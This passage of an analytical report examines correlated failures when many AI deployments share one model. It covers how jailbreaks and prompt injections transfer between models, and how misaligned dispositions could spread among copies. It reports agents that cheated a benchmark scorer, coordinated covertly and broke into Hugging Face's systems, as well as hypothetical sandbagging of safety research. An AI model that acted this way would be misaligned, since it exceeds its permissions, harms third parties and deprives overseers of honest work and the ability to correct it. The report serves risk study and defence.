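# Common-mode vulnerabilities when many AI deployments share one model: transferable attacks and correlated misalignment

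## How a flaw in a shared model changes the odds of failure

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Training a leading model is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so developers train it once and run many copies. Each copy, with its own conversation or task, is an instance. A deployment is a product or system built on the model, such as a bank's customer-service assistant or an agent that writes and tests code. Deployments differ in their instructions, tools, filters and users, but thousands of them may use the same weights.

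Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect this pattern to last. Only well-resourced companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they can spread the cost over millions of instances. Many AI agents will therefore probably run on a few similar models and share the same failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases. They note, however, that newcomers such as DeepSeek had recently produced cheaper models that performed as well as the best. When many deployments depend on the same model or very similar ones, the situation is commonly called a monoculture.

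The flaw can take several forms. The model may have a blind spot for some kind of input. It may comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse if someone words the request a particular way. Or it may be misaligned, meaning that training has left it with a tendency to act against what its developers and users intend.

In engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when several components fail at once from one shared cause. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, a 2018 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a power plant where an emergency diesel generator failed to start during a monthly test because fresh paint had bound two rods in its fuel linkage. The guide treats this as a potential common-cause failure, even though nobody had recently painted the other generator. Staff had failed to check that the equipment still worked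 after maintenance, the same procedure covered both generators, and on a different schedule painters could have disabled both before anyone ran a test. The guide also notes that failures from a shared cause need not happen at the same instant or break the same part. A single flaw in a language model could likewise lead to a leaked password in one deployment and an unauthorised refund in another.

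The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, applies this reasoning to AI. Widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure, because a fault in one model spreads to every application that uses it. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had found little research on how to predict or mitigate such failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. The same paper lists cloud outages, bugs in popular applications and the sudden withdrawal of a widely used model as ways that deployments can fail together, besides a flaw in shared weights.

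### A thousand deployments

Suppose 1,000 deployments each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month. The expected number of failures is 10 whether or not the failures are independent, because expected values always add. Dependence does change how widely the number of failures varies around 10.

If the deployments fail independently, the monthly number of failures stays close to its average. The standard deviation is about 3, and the chance of 30 or more failures in a month is below one in a million. If one shared cause produces every failure, no deployment fails in 99 months out of 100, and all 1,000 fail together in the remaining month.

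Most real cases lie somewhere between, and the failure correlation ρ measures where. It runs from 0, when the failure of one deployment carries no information about another, to 1, when they always fail together. For n deployments that each fail with probability p, the variance of the number of failures is

np(1−p)(1 + (n−1)ρ).

The formula follows from adding two kinds of terms. Each of the n deployments contributes its own variance, p(1−p), and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of different deployments contributes a covariance of ρp(1−p). With a thousand deployments, there are 999 ordered pairs for every deployment, which is why a modest correlation has such a large effect.

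| Failure correlation ρ | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Independent deployments with the same relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | about 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

The last column is n divided by 1 + (n−1)ρ. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand deployments average out failures about as well as ten independent ones, and adding more barely helps. If failures are independent, the share of deployments that fail in a month gets closer to 1% as the number of deployments grows. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of that share never drops below about 3.1 percentage points, however many deployments there are. An insurer that covers all of them loses most of the benefit of pooling risks.

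An individual operator cannot detect this from its own records, because its chance of failure is 1% in every row of the table. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on operational resilience in British finance, argues that when banks and other financial firms build their services on a handful of external models, the sector acquires a dependency that no firm can see from its own position or remove through its own controls.

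### Backups with a fault in common

Correlation does more harm where people have installed several systems so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose three AI checkers review the same software and each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the share of faults that all three miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the share is 10%, because the second and third checkers catch nothing that the first missed.

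Reliability engineers have a simple way to handle the cases in between. The beta-factor model, which the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 suggests, divides each unit's failure probability q into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every unit together, and the rest strikes each unit separately. The probability that all three fail is then approximately

βq + ((1−β)q)³.

With q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.01 + 0.0007, or about 1.1%. The three checkers together therefore miss almost eleven times as many faults as they would if their misses were independent, even though only a tenth of each checker's misses have a shared cause. Nearly all of the 1.1% comes from the first term, which doesn't depend on the number of checkers, so adding more of the same kind cannot bring the miss rate below 1%. Halving β with the original three brings it down to about 0.6%.

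The NRC uses a more general version, the alpha-factor model. For two redundant units, the joint failure probability is (α₁Q)² + α₂Q, where Q is the total failure probability of one unit, α₁ is the fraction of failure events that involve a single unit, and α₂ is the fraction that involve both. α₂ corresponds to β. With three or more units, the model also includes causes that disable some units but not all, which the beta-factor model leaves out.

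After one unit fails, the NRC's analysts use the same quantities to put the chance that the second also fails at α₁Q + α₂. If Q is 1% and α₂ is 10%, the second unit's chance of failure rises from 1% to almost 11%. The analysts do not cancel this increase if the second unit then passes a test, because it could still fail later from the same cause. An operator who learns that another company's deployment of the same model has failed is in a similar position, and a week without incident on its own system is only weak evidence that it won't fail too.

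*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example of the problem inside one organisation. A bank's fraud-detection system has five specialised agents, all fine-tuned variants of one base model. Criminals find a linguistic pattern that the base model consistently misreads. All five agents pass the fraudulent transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they all agree. Agreement among independent agents would be good evidence, but these agents share a flaw, so their agreement is worth little more than a single opinion. The paper distinguishes this from conformity, in which agents persuade each other of an error. Here the agents would fail even if they never communicated.

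Reid and colleagues also propose giving every agent the same set of transactions, including types of fraud absent from the training data, to see whether the agents miss the same ones. This is a sensible way to estimate β, but it can only reveal blind spots that the testers thought to test for. The obvious remedy for shared blind spots is to use agents with different base models, though Reid and colleagues expect even those to share some weaknesses because of similar architectures and overlapping training data.

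### Same weights, different behaviour

The calculations so far take the amount of sharing as given. Even with identical weights, two instances can have ρ below 1, because they receive different instructions and conversations, they sit behind different filters, and the software that runs them usually picks each word partly at random. A flaw that both have may affect only one of them on a given day.

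A model with two levels captures this. At the upper level, the shared model either has a serious flaw, with probability π, or does not. At the lower level, if the flaw exists, each instance fails with probability s, independently of the others. If it does not exist, nothing fails. Then:

- One instance fails with probability πs.
- Two given instances both fail with probability πs².
- Their covariance is πs² − (πs)², which equals πs²(1−π).
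- The variance of each is πs(1−πs).

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

ρ = s(1−π) / (1−πs).

Suppose the shared model has a flaw with probability π = 0.01, and a flaw causes any given instance to fail with probability s = 0.5. Each instance then has a 0.5% chance of failing, so the expected number of failures among 1,000 instances is 5. But there is a 99% chance that the model is sound and nothing fails, and a 1% chance that it is flawed and about 500 instances fail. The correlation between failures in any two instances, ρ, is about 0.5 in this example, and it is close to s whenever π is small.

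Adding copies of one model makes it less likely that all of them fail, but it does not reduce π, the probability that a flaw exists. Three copies all fail with probability πs³, or 0.125% in the example. If a flaw exists, there is still an 87.5% chance that at least one of the three behaves properly. Someone who assumed the failures were independent would have calculated the probability that all three fail as (πs)³, which is 10,000 times too small.

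Much then depends on s, over which operators have some influence. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, accepts that reliance on a few AI systems could expose many targets at once, but suggests that instructing models to vary their behaviour could reduce the exposure. In the two-level model, this works to the extent that it lowers s. An attacker who can try repeatedly raises s, since several attempts to exploit a flaw that works half the time will usually include a success.

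π is harder to pin down. Bengio and colleagues note that the spread of one model across many sectors makes thorough testing before release very difficult. The value of 0.01 here is an illustration, and nobody has a measured figure to put in its place.

The correlation by itself can also mislead. Suppose that sound models fail occasionally too, at a rate of 1% per instance. With π and s as before, ρ drops from 0.5 to about 0.16, although the danger of losing some 500 instances at once has not changed at all. The ordinary failures merely dilute the statistic. And two groups of deployments can have the same p and the same ρ but quite different worst cases. Go back to 1,000 deployments with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1:

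- One way to get these numbers is a 0.1% chance that everything fails together, with independent failures the rest of the time.
- Another is a model with a 9% chance of a flaw that causes about 11% of instances to fail.

The standard deviation is 32 in both cases. The chance that more than 100 deployments fail is 0.1% in the first case and about 7% in the second, but there is a realistic chance that all deployments will fail only in the first. Anyone planning for emergencies needs to know which case they face, and they can't determine that from an estimate of ρ.

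### When correlation matters

When the total harm is the sum of the harms from each failure, sharing a model doesn't change the expected loss. If each failed deployment costs $10,000 to fix, the expected bill for the original thousand deployments is $100,000 a month at every value of ρ. A government or very large company that can absorb a bad month therefore has no reason to pay for different models based on these losses alone. An insurer with limited reserves does, because it could go bankrupt if all the claims arrive in the same month.

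Correlation raises the expected loss when harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it plausibly does for many services. If one company's assistant stops working, customers can phone the company or go to a competitor, but if every company's assistant stops, the phone lines jam and the competitors have the same problem. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures. Expected harm is then the variance of that number plus the square of its mean, which comes to 110 units when failures are independent, about 1,100 at ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 when they are fully shared.

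Correlation also matters wherever people rely on backups. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most application developers keep a backup running with a different provider, so a failure in one provider's models would not take down every application at once. This protects against outages, but it does less against a flaw that nobody has noticed, because no one switches to the backup until the main system visibly fails. A backup may also work for one firm but not for a whole industry. *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that firms should judge their plans for replacing a provider with the rest of the sector in mind. Hundreds of firms may have chosen the same replacement, which would then have to take all their traffic at once.

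Recovery can depend on some systems still working. A security team that uses AI agents to find and repair compromised software will struggle if the same flaw has compromised its agents. If a thousand deployments failed independently, more than a few dozen would almost never be down at once, and the others could keep working while engineers fixed them, whereas fully shared failures would take down all thousand together.

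Correlation helps when a single failure does all the damage. For example, 1,000 deployments might hold the same secret, which any one of them could leak. If they fail independently, at least one will fail in practically every month, whereas if they always fail together, the chance of a failure in any given month is 1%.

The analysis so far treats p, the chance that a given deployment fails, as fixed. This is reasonable for accidents but less so for attacks, because attackers have much more reason to look for a flaw that gets them into a thousand deployments than for one that gets them into a single deployment. Sharing a model may therefore raise p as well as the correlation between failures. If it does, the expected loss rises even when the total harm is just the sum of the harms from each failure.

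## Attacks that work on many deployments and on other models

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, which the model follows against its user's wishes. Claims about how far such an attack reaches come in three kinds, and it is easy to confuse them:

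- A universal attack is one text that works for many different requests or tasks.
- An attack repeats if it also works in other deployments of the same model.
- An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one its maker aimed it at.

An attack can have one of these properties without the others. A text that unlocks every kind of forbidden request on one model may have no effect on other models. A text that tells an agent to use a particular bank's payment tool may work on several models, but it will fail in any deployment that lacks the tool. In the two-level model, repetition corresponds to s, the chance that a given instance fails if the shared model has the flaw. Transfer determines whether deployments on other models also fail.

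### Suffixes from open models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of transfer in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used an automated search to find text suffixes that made open models answer harmful requests when added to the end of them. They then tried the same suffixes on commercial models whose weights they could not see.

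They fitted the suffixes to 25 harmful requests and tested them on others. When they fitted and tested a suffix on the same model, Llama 2 7B, it worked for 84% of the new requests, which is evidence of universality alone. The results on commercial models, for 388 new requests, combine universality with transfer:

| Model | No suffix | One suffix | Several suffixes tried in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
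| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The single suffix came from a search on two open model families, Vicuna and Guanaco. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked.

GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable, possibly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes Vicuna in some sense a distilled version of GPT-3.5. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and image-recognition researchers already knew that attacks transfer easily between distilled models. Zou, Wang and colleagues, who suggested this explanation, proposed testing it by distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way and checking whether the success rate rises. They also pointed out that distillation can't fully explain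 why the attacks transfer, because the suffixes had some success on models that probably had quite different training.

All of these models are now old, and the percentages are no guide to current ones.

### Competitions against AI agents

Later evidence comes mostly from attacks devised by people rather than found by automated searches. In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated deployments, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

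The organisers then tried attacks made for one model on the others. Attacks that had worked against robust models tended to work against weaker ones too, and models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. The paper warns of "correlated failures across different AI systems". Between 15% and 50% of attacks transfer, according to a summary in *Current State of AI Agent Security* of a talk by Zou, one of the organisers.

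*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a harder task. Participants controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code comment, and had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37.

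To measure transfer, the organisers took a sample of 2,679 successful attacks and ran each one on every model that could process it. These success rates are much higher, because every attack in the sample had already worked at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, failed against 45% of the sample. Transfer went mostly in one direction, from robust models to weak ones:

| Attacks that had broken | Success on other models |
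|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus, more than 10% on all others |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% on Opus, 1% on Sonnet, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that gets past strong safety training must exploit a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Simple tricks work only on weak models. CAISI, the US government centre that contributed to the analysis, gives a similar account in its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

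The explanation is plausible, but the top row of the table is based on only 44 attacks. These come from the few scenarios in which Opus failed, and most models may do badly in those scenarios. Part of the gap between 44–81% and the lower rows could therefore reflect the scenarios rather than the attacks.

The transfer rates may also be inflated because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Gemini 3 Pro is a partial check on this. It was not in the competition, so nobody had adapted an attack to it, and 16% of the sampled attacks still worked.

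Some of the attacks were also universal. The organisers searched the successful texts for groups with nearly identical wording and found a template that had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. It presents the conversation as a simulation. The group contains 63 successful texts, so it covers at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of those scenarios and models. These figures show how widely the template worked, but they don't give its success rate because they leave out failed attempts.

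Even so, templates of this kind visibly affected the competition. The running totals of successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time participants discovered them. A single participant contributed all the texts in each of the four largest groups by number of scenarios, so one person's discovery can work in many scenarios.

All of these rates probably overstate how often an attacker would succeed in one try against a real product. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to find out separately what tools an agent has, or which email to make it delete.

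### Newer models

Gray Swan has repeated the prompt-injection competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer model, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan relaunched its competition platform with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The newest round in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the round was not limited to prompt injection. Still, even the best models can be broken, and the differences between models remain large. The tracker's summary gives no transfer rates.

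*CounterSteer* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, includes a smaller set of transfer data. Some teams of attackers submitted the same text against two models that both used this defence. Of 285 texts that worked on at least one model, 22 worked on both, so a text that worked on one model had about a 14% chance of working on the other. This is well below most of the rates that Dziemian and colleagues found, though it depends on which texts the teams chose to submit against both models.

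Fixed attack texts may also be losing their value as a test. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, and that OpenAI has trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that a model trained to attack one leading model could also attack others, so two models can be vulnerable to the same attacker even if no single text works on both.

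Developers' defences differ too. The research group FAR.AI ran the same tests on four leading models and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

### Why the same text works on different models

A language model turns its input into lists of numbers, called representations, and computes its answer from them. If two models represent inputs similarly, a text that exploits a flaw in one model's representations might exploit the same flaw in the other's. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested this idea in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which make 380 ordered pairs.

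They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, they found the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest to each prompt's own. The similarity of two models is the number of these neighbour links found in both models, divided by the number found in at least one. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure does not depend on how the models refuse dangerous requests.

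They then combined 33 jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 jailbreak attempts, and collected ten answers to each from every model. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A jailbreak's strength on a model is its average score over the ten answers, and its success is its highest score. For each pair of models, they measured how well strength on the first predicted success on the second. They did this by calculating the probability that a jailbreak that works on the second model was stronger on the first than a jailbreak that fails on the second. A value of 0.5 would mean that strength on the first model didn't predict success on the second.

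The more similar two models were, the better the prediction tended to be, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This correlation could have another cause, such as shared training data. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly, through distillation. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. They also trained the student on its own refusals to preserve its safeguards. Similarity rose in all three pairs, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

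This is close to the test that Zou, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, and it supports their account of Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The evidence covers only three pairs of fairly small open models, and only attacks that pass from student to teacher. If the result holds more widely, two products built on models with different names may still share weaknesses because one model learned from the other's answers. Withholding answers to dangerous questions would not prevent this.

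*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, October 2025) found that text attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, while attacks that alter its representations directly generally do not.

Their mathematical argument uses two networks that give identical outputs but represent inputs differently. The first computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation of input x, a list of H numbers, and w is a list of weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel out, so any change to the input affects both outputs equally.

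Suppose an attacker adds a list of numbers δ to the representation. The output of the first network changes by w·δ, and the output of the second by w·(Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack of a given size on the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first has mean 0 and variance 1/H. With H = 4,096, the second change is typically less than 2% of the size of the first, and half the time it has the opposite sign.

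Gupta and colleagues found the same in real language models. They optimised lists of numbers that are placed in front of a model's input and bypass the step that turns words into numbers. These attacks could jailbreak the model they were optimised on but almost never worked on separately developed ones.

The two papers are compatible because they use "similarity" in different senses. The measure Angell and colleagues used depends only on which prompts are near each other, so it doesn't change if one model's representations are a rotated version of another's. Each model converts text into its own internal coordinates, where the same flaw may appear in rotated form, but a list of numbers made for one model's coordinates is meaningless in another's. Outsiders can normally send a deployment only ordinary inputs such as text, so the failure of representation attacks to transfer offers operators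 little protection.

Earlier researchers had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that process both images and text. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the component that converts images for the language model, which represents the same picture very differently in each system. Text attacks on the same kind of system did transfer, with success rates from 0 to 100%, and showed some sign of working better on systems with the same underlying language model.

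### The same attack in other deployments of one model

An attack that works on one deployment may fail on another, because chance, instructions and filters can make instances of one model behave differently. Fine-tuning could have the same effect.

Chance alone has a large effect on whether an attack succeeds. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the model that each had originally broken, in the same scenario, many failed. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again in at least 50% of cases, about as often as attacks on much less robust models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Working attacks on robust models are therefore harder to find, but no less reliable once found.

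Each attack had only one rerun, so a figure like 50% could mean that every attack works half the time, or that half of them always work and the rest succeeded once by luck. In the first case, an attacker who tries the same text five times has a 97% chance of at least one success, while in the second, repeating the attack doesn't help. Angell and colleagues collected ten answers per prompt for this reason, and they note that GPT-4 has given varying answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

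An attack may depend on details of the deployment it was written for, such as its instructions and tools. Zou, Lin and colleagues found that most successful attacks in the 2025 competition were tailored to one scenario and one model, but others worked much more widely. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. The scenarios differed in both goals and instructions, so these figures mix repetition with universality. Neither competition ran the cleaner test of varying only the instructions while keeping the goal and tools the same.

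Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model or comes out of it. In 2023, Claude's chat website appeared to screen requests before the model answered, while the developer interface did not, so the same attack could fail on the website and succeed through the developer interface. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch such filters off, so their results describe models without filters rather than finished products. Angell and colleagues favour external filters because operators can inspect and upgrade them without retraining the model. Zou, Wang and colleagues were more pessimistic, pointing out that attackers in image recognition had learned to defeat the detector and the model together. If a provider uses the same filter for every deployment, the filter becomes another shared component that can fail everywhere at once.

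Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular use, changes the model's weights but doesn't necessarily stop an attack from working. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved versions along the way, which gave them 13 related models. Attacks on representations, which had failed between separately developed models, consistently carried over between these versions, often with no loss of success. The versions' representations were still almost aligned, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for separately developed models. Text attacks need less alignment than this, so they would probably carry over too. This makes the blind spot in Reid and colleagues' hypothetical bank, where all five agents were fine-tuned variants of one base model, more believable. However,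 the fine-tuning was fairly light, at no more than 800 steps, and heavier training might separate the versions further.

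## When copies of one model share a misaligned disposition

An outside attacker has to find a flaw before using it, but a model can also do harm without an attacker if training has left it with a misaligned disposition. The argument that copies of a misaligned model would fail together has four premises:

1. A model's weights store its dispositions.
2. All copies of the model have the same weights.
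3. Tests that miss a flaw in one copy miss it in all of them.
4. Some situations reach many copies at once, and one of these could trigger the flaw everywhere.

The second premise is true by definition for exact copies, and roughly true for lightly fine-tuned variants. The first needs qualifying, because a copy's behavior also depends on its instructions and what it has read. Copies share a tendency to behave a certain way in certain circumstances, which they may never encounter.

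The third premise holds because testing a thousand copies amounts to testing one copy a thousand times. Extra runs help to find a flaw that appears at random in one run out of a thousand, but they help much less if the flaw depends on a rare situation. If the trigger occurs in one conversation out of a million and testers try 100,000 typical conversations, there is a 90% chance that they never see the flaw. The same trigger could later become common, for example if it turned up in a news story that every copy reads.

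Paul Christiano described a joint failure of this general kind in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. In his scenario, society relies on many automated systems, some of which have learned to seek influence and behave well only while it benefits them. During a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack, a few systems go wrong. The disruption takes others further from their training conditions, and they fail too. Christiano called this a correlated automation failure, and it doesn't require the systems to be copies of each other.

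Evan Hubinger discussed this risk in a 2020 post, *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. Because training is expensive, he expected the most advanced AI systems to be mostly copies or close variants of each other, and competitors to imitate the leader's methods. All of these systems would then probably be about equally well aligned. That helps if developers align the first one properly, but if they don't, there may be no trustworthy system of similar ability to restrain the others.

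### Three routes to joint failure

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough that training and evaluation could plausibly miss them. Either kind can make copies of a model fail together, as can contact between agents.

If the shared disposition is pervasive, each copy misbehaves in most situations, so the copies can fail together without communicating. But this kind of flaw is the easiest to find before release, because almost any test could reveal it unless the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

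Copies with a shared trigger behave well until they encounter a particular feature of their surroundings. Here too, they can misbehave in the same way without communicating, because the same feature reaches all of them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Will Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) gives the example of a code repository shared by all of an AI company's agents. If something in the repository makes agents misaligned, it could affect every agent that encounters it. An attacker could also plant the trigger through prompt injection.

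The third route is spread from agent to agent, which does need a communication channel. One agent misbehaves, others read its messages, and some of them copy it. If 20 agents read each misbehaving agent's messages and 10% of them adopt the behaviour, each agent converts two more and the number of new cases doubles every round. If only 4% adopt it, each converts 0.8 on average and the behaviour dies out. Copies of one model are probably persuaded by similar things, which would make spread easier among them than in a mixed group.

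Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found, according to Anderson, that misaligned ideas can spread between agents but that the risk is currently easy to mitigate. Anderson suggests that this result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would really emerge and spread in a large group. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied spread through subliminal associations, in which text can pass on a tendency without stating it. Filters and monitors would have much more trouble with these.

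Anthropic considers pervasive misalignment less likely than context-dependent misalignment. The Risk Report rates severe, unnoticed pervasive misalignment as very unlikely. It rates the expected harm from unnoticed context-dependent misalignment as low, but with less confidence. The company's earlier *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives part of the reasoning. Anthropic sees no reason to expect context-dependent misalignment to be strategic or consistent across contexts. The main danger would come from a context that reliably triggers misbehaviour and happens to offer a good opportunity for harm, which the company expects to be "rare, but possible".

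In a commentary also titled *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the narrow context that triggers a disposition could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a disposition would count as context-dependent, yet it could appear in almost every real deployment. Anderson finds Anthropic's assessment of present risks broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates how widely context-dependent failures could be correlated, especially as developers train more agents to work in groups.

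### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the break-in from about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety research group.

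OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they sought Hugging Face's data to help them deceive the benchmark's automated scorer. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these evaluations and used models with a reduced tendency to refuse cybersecurity requests, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a finished product would behave this way.

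The start of the incident is evidence for a shared trigger. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced an internal system that earlier agents had used to communicate, which erased their messages. New agents began work on the evening of 7 July. Within about 26 hours they had set up two message boards, and the agent that founded the larger one didn't know about the other. Agents that had never been in contact had the same idea, as expected if similar dispositions met similar obstacles. According to OpenAI's technical report, such communication began in May. Some of it took place during training, so the models may have learned the habit there.

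But the trigger affected only some of the agents. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. If 30% of at least 20,000 agents had such a task, that is at least 6,000 agents, and no more than a fifth of that number reached the message board.

Among agents that did reach it, behaviour was far more uniform. On 11 July, soon after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Anderson quotes reasoning that OpenAI presented at a security conference, in which one agent said it should continue because of "peers doing it". TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals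 more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* reports that the message board made some agents more willing to take risks.

The behavior seems to have spread from agent to agent, but agents may have passed on the means to attack as well as the willingness, since they also shared credentials and working techniques. Perhaps many would have attacked alone if they had known how, which would fit the rise in participation just after a technical breakthrough. The agents' remarks about their peers suggest that willingness spread as well. A cleaner test would be to give isolated agents the same information without telling them that others were attacking. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those on it may have been easier to persuade than the rest.

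Training probably contributed. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that agents became too ready to defer to each other because it had trained them to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to gain information for the group. But agents also duplicated work, came into conflict and had trouble with impersonation.

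About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Without knowing how many copies of each OpenAI launched, we can't tell whether the research model was more prone to attack. Both models took part, so the behaviour was not confined to a single set of weights, although both came from the same developer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated without permission, using public code repositories to do so across separate test runs.

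### Worse work on safety research

Copies can also do harm together without contact. Anthropic assesses the risk of diffuse sandbagging, in which a model quietly does worse safety research than it could, across many tasks. In a hypothetical case, a model completes 16% of a set of coding tasks when users present the work as capabilities research, but only 10% when they present the same work as safety research, and it does not disclose the difference.

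In this case, the copies would fail together through a shared trigger, the task description. If the disposition is in the weights, every copy has it, and no copy needs information about what the others are doing.

A six-percentage-point difference would be almost impossible to notice in any one task, because the model fails most items under either description. Over 1,000 items, the model would complete about 100 instead of 160. If the outcomes were otherwise independent, chance would typically move the total by only about 12. An AI company that gave all its safety research to copies of such a model could lose more than a third of the output without any single result looking suspicious.

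### Would the errors cancel out?

If a misaligned model's failures were mostly random, its copies would fail in different ways and at different times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the errors into a systematic part and a random part.

Suppose the right answer to a task is a number, and many copies of a model attempt it. The bias is the distance between their average answer and the right one. The variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around their average. The average squared error is then

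Error = Bias² + Variance.

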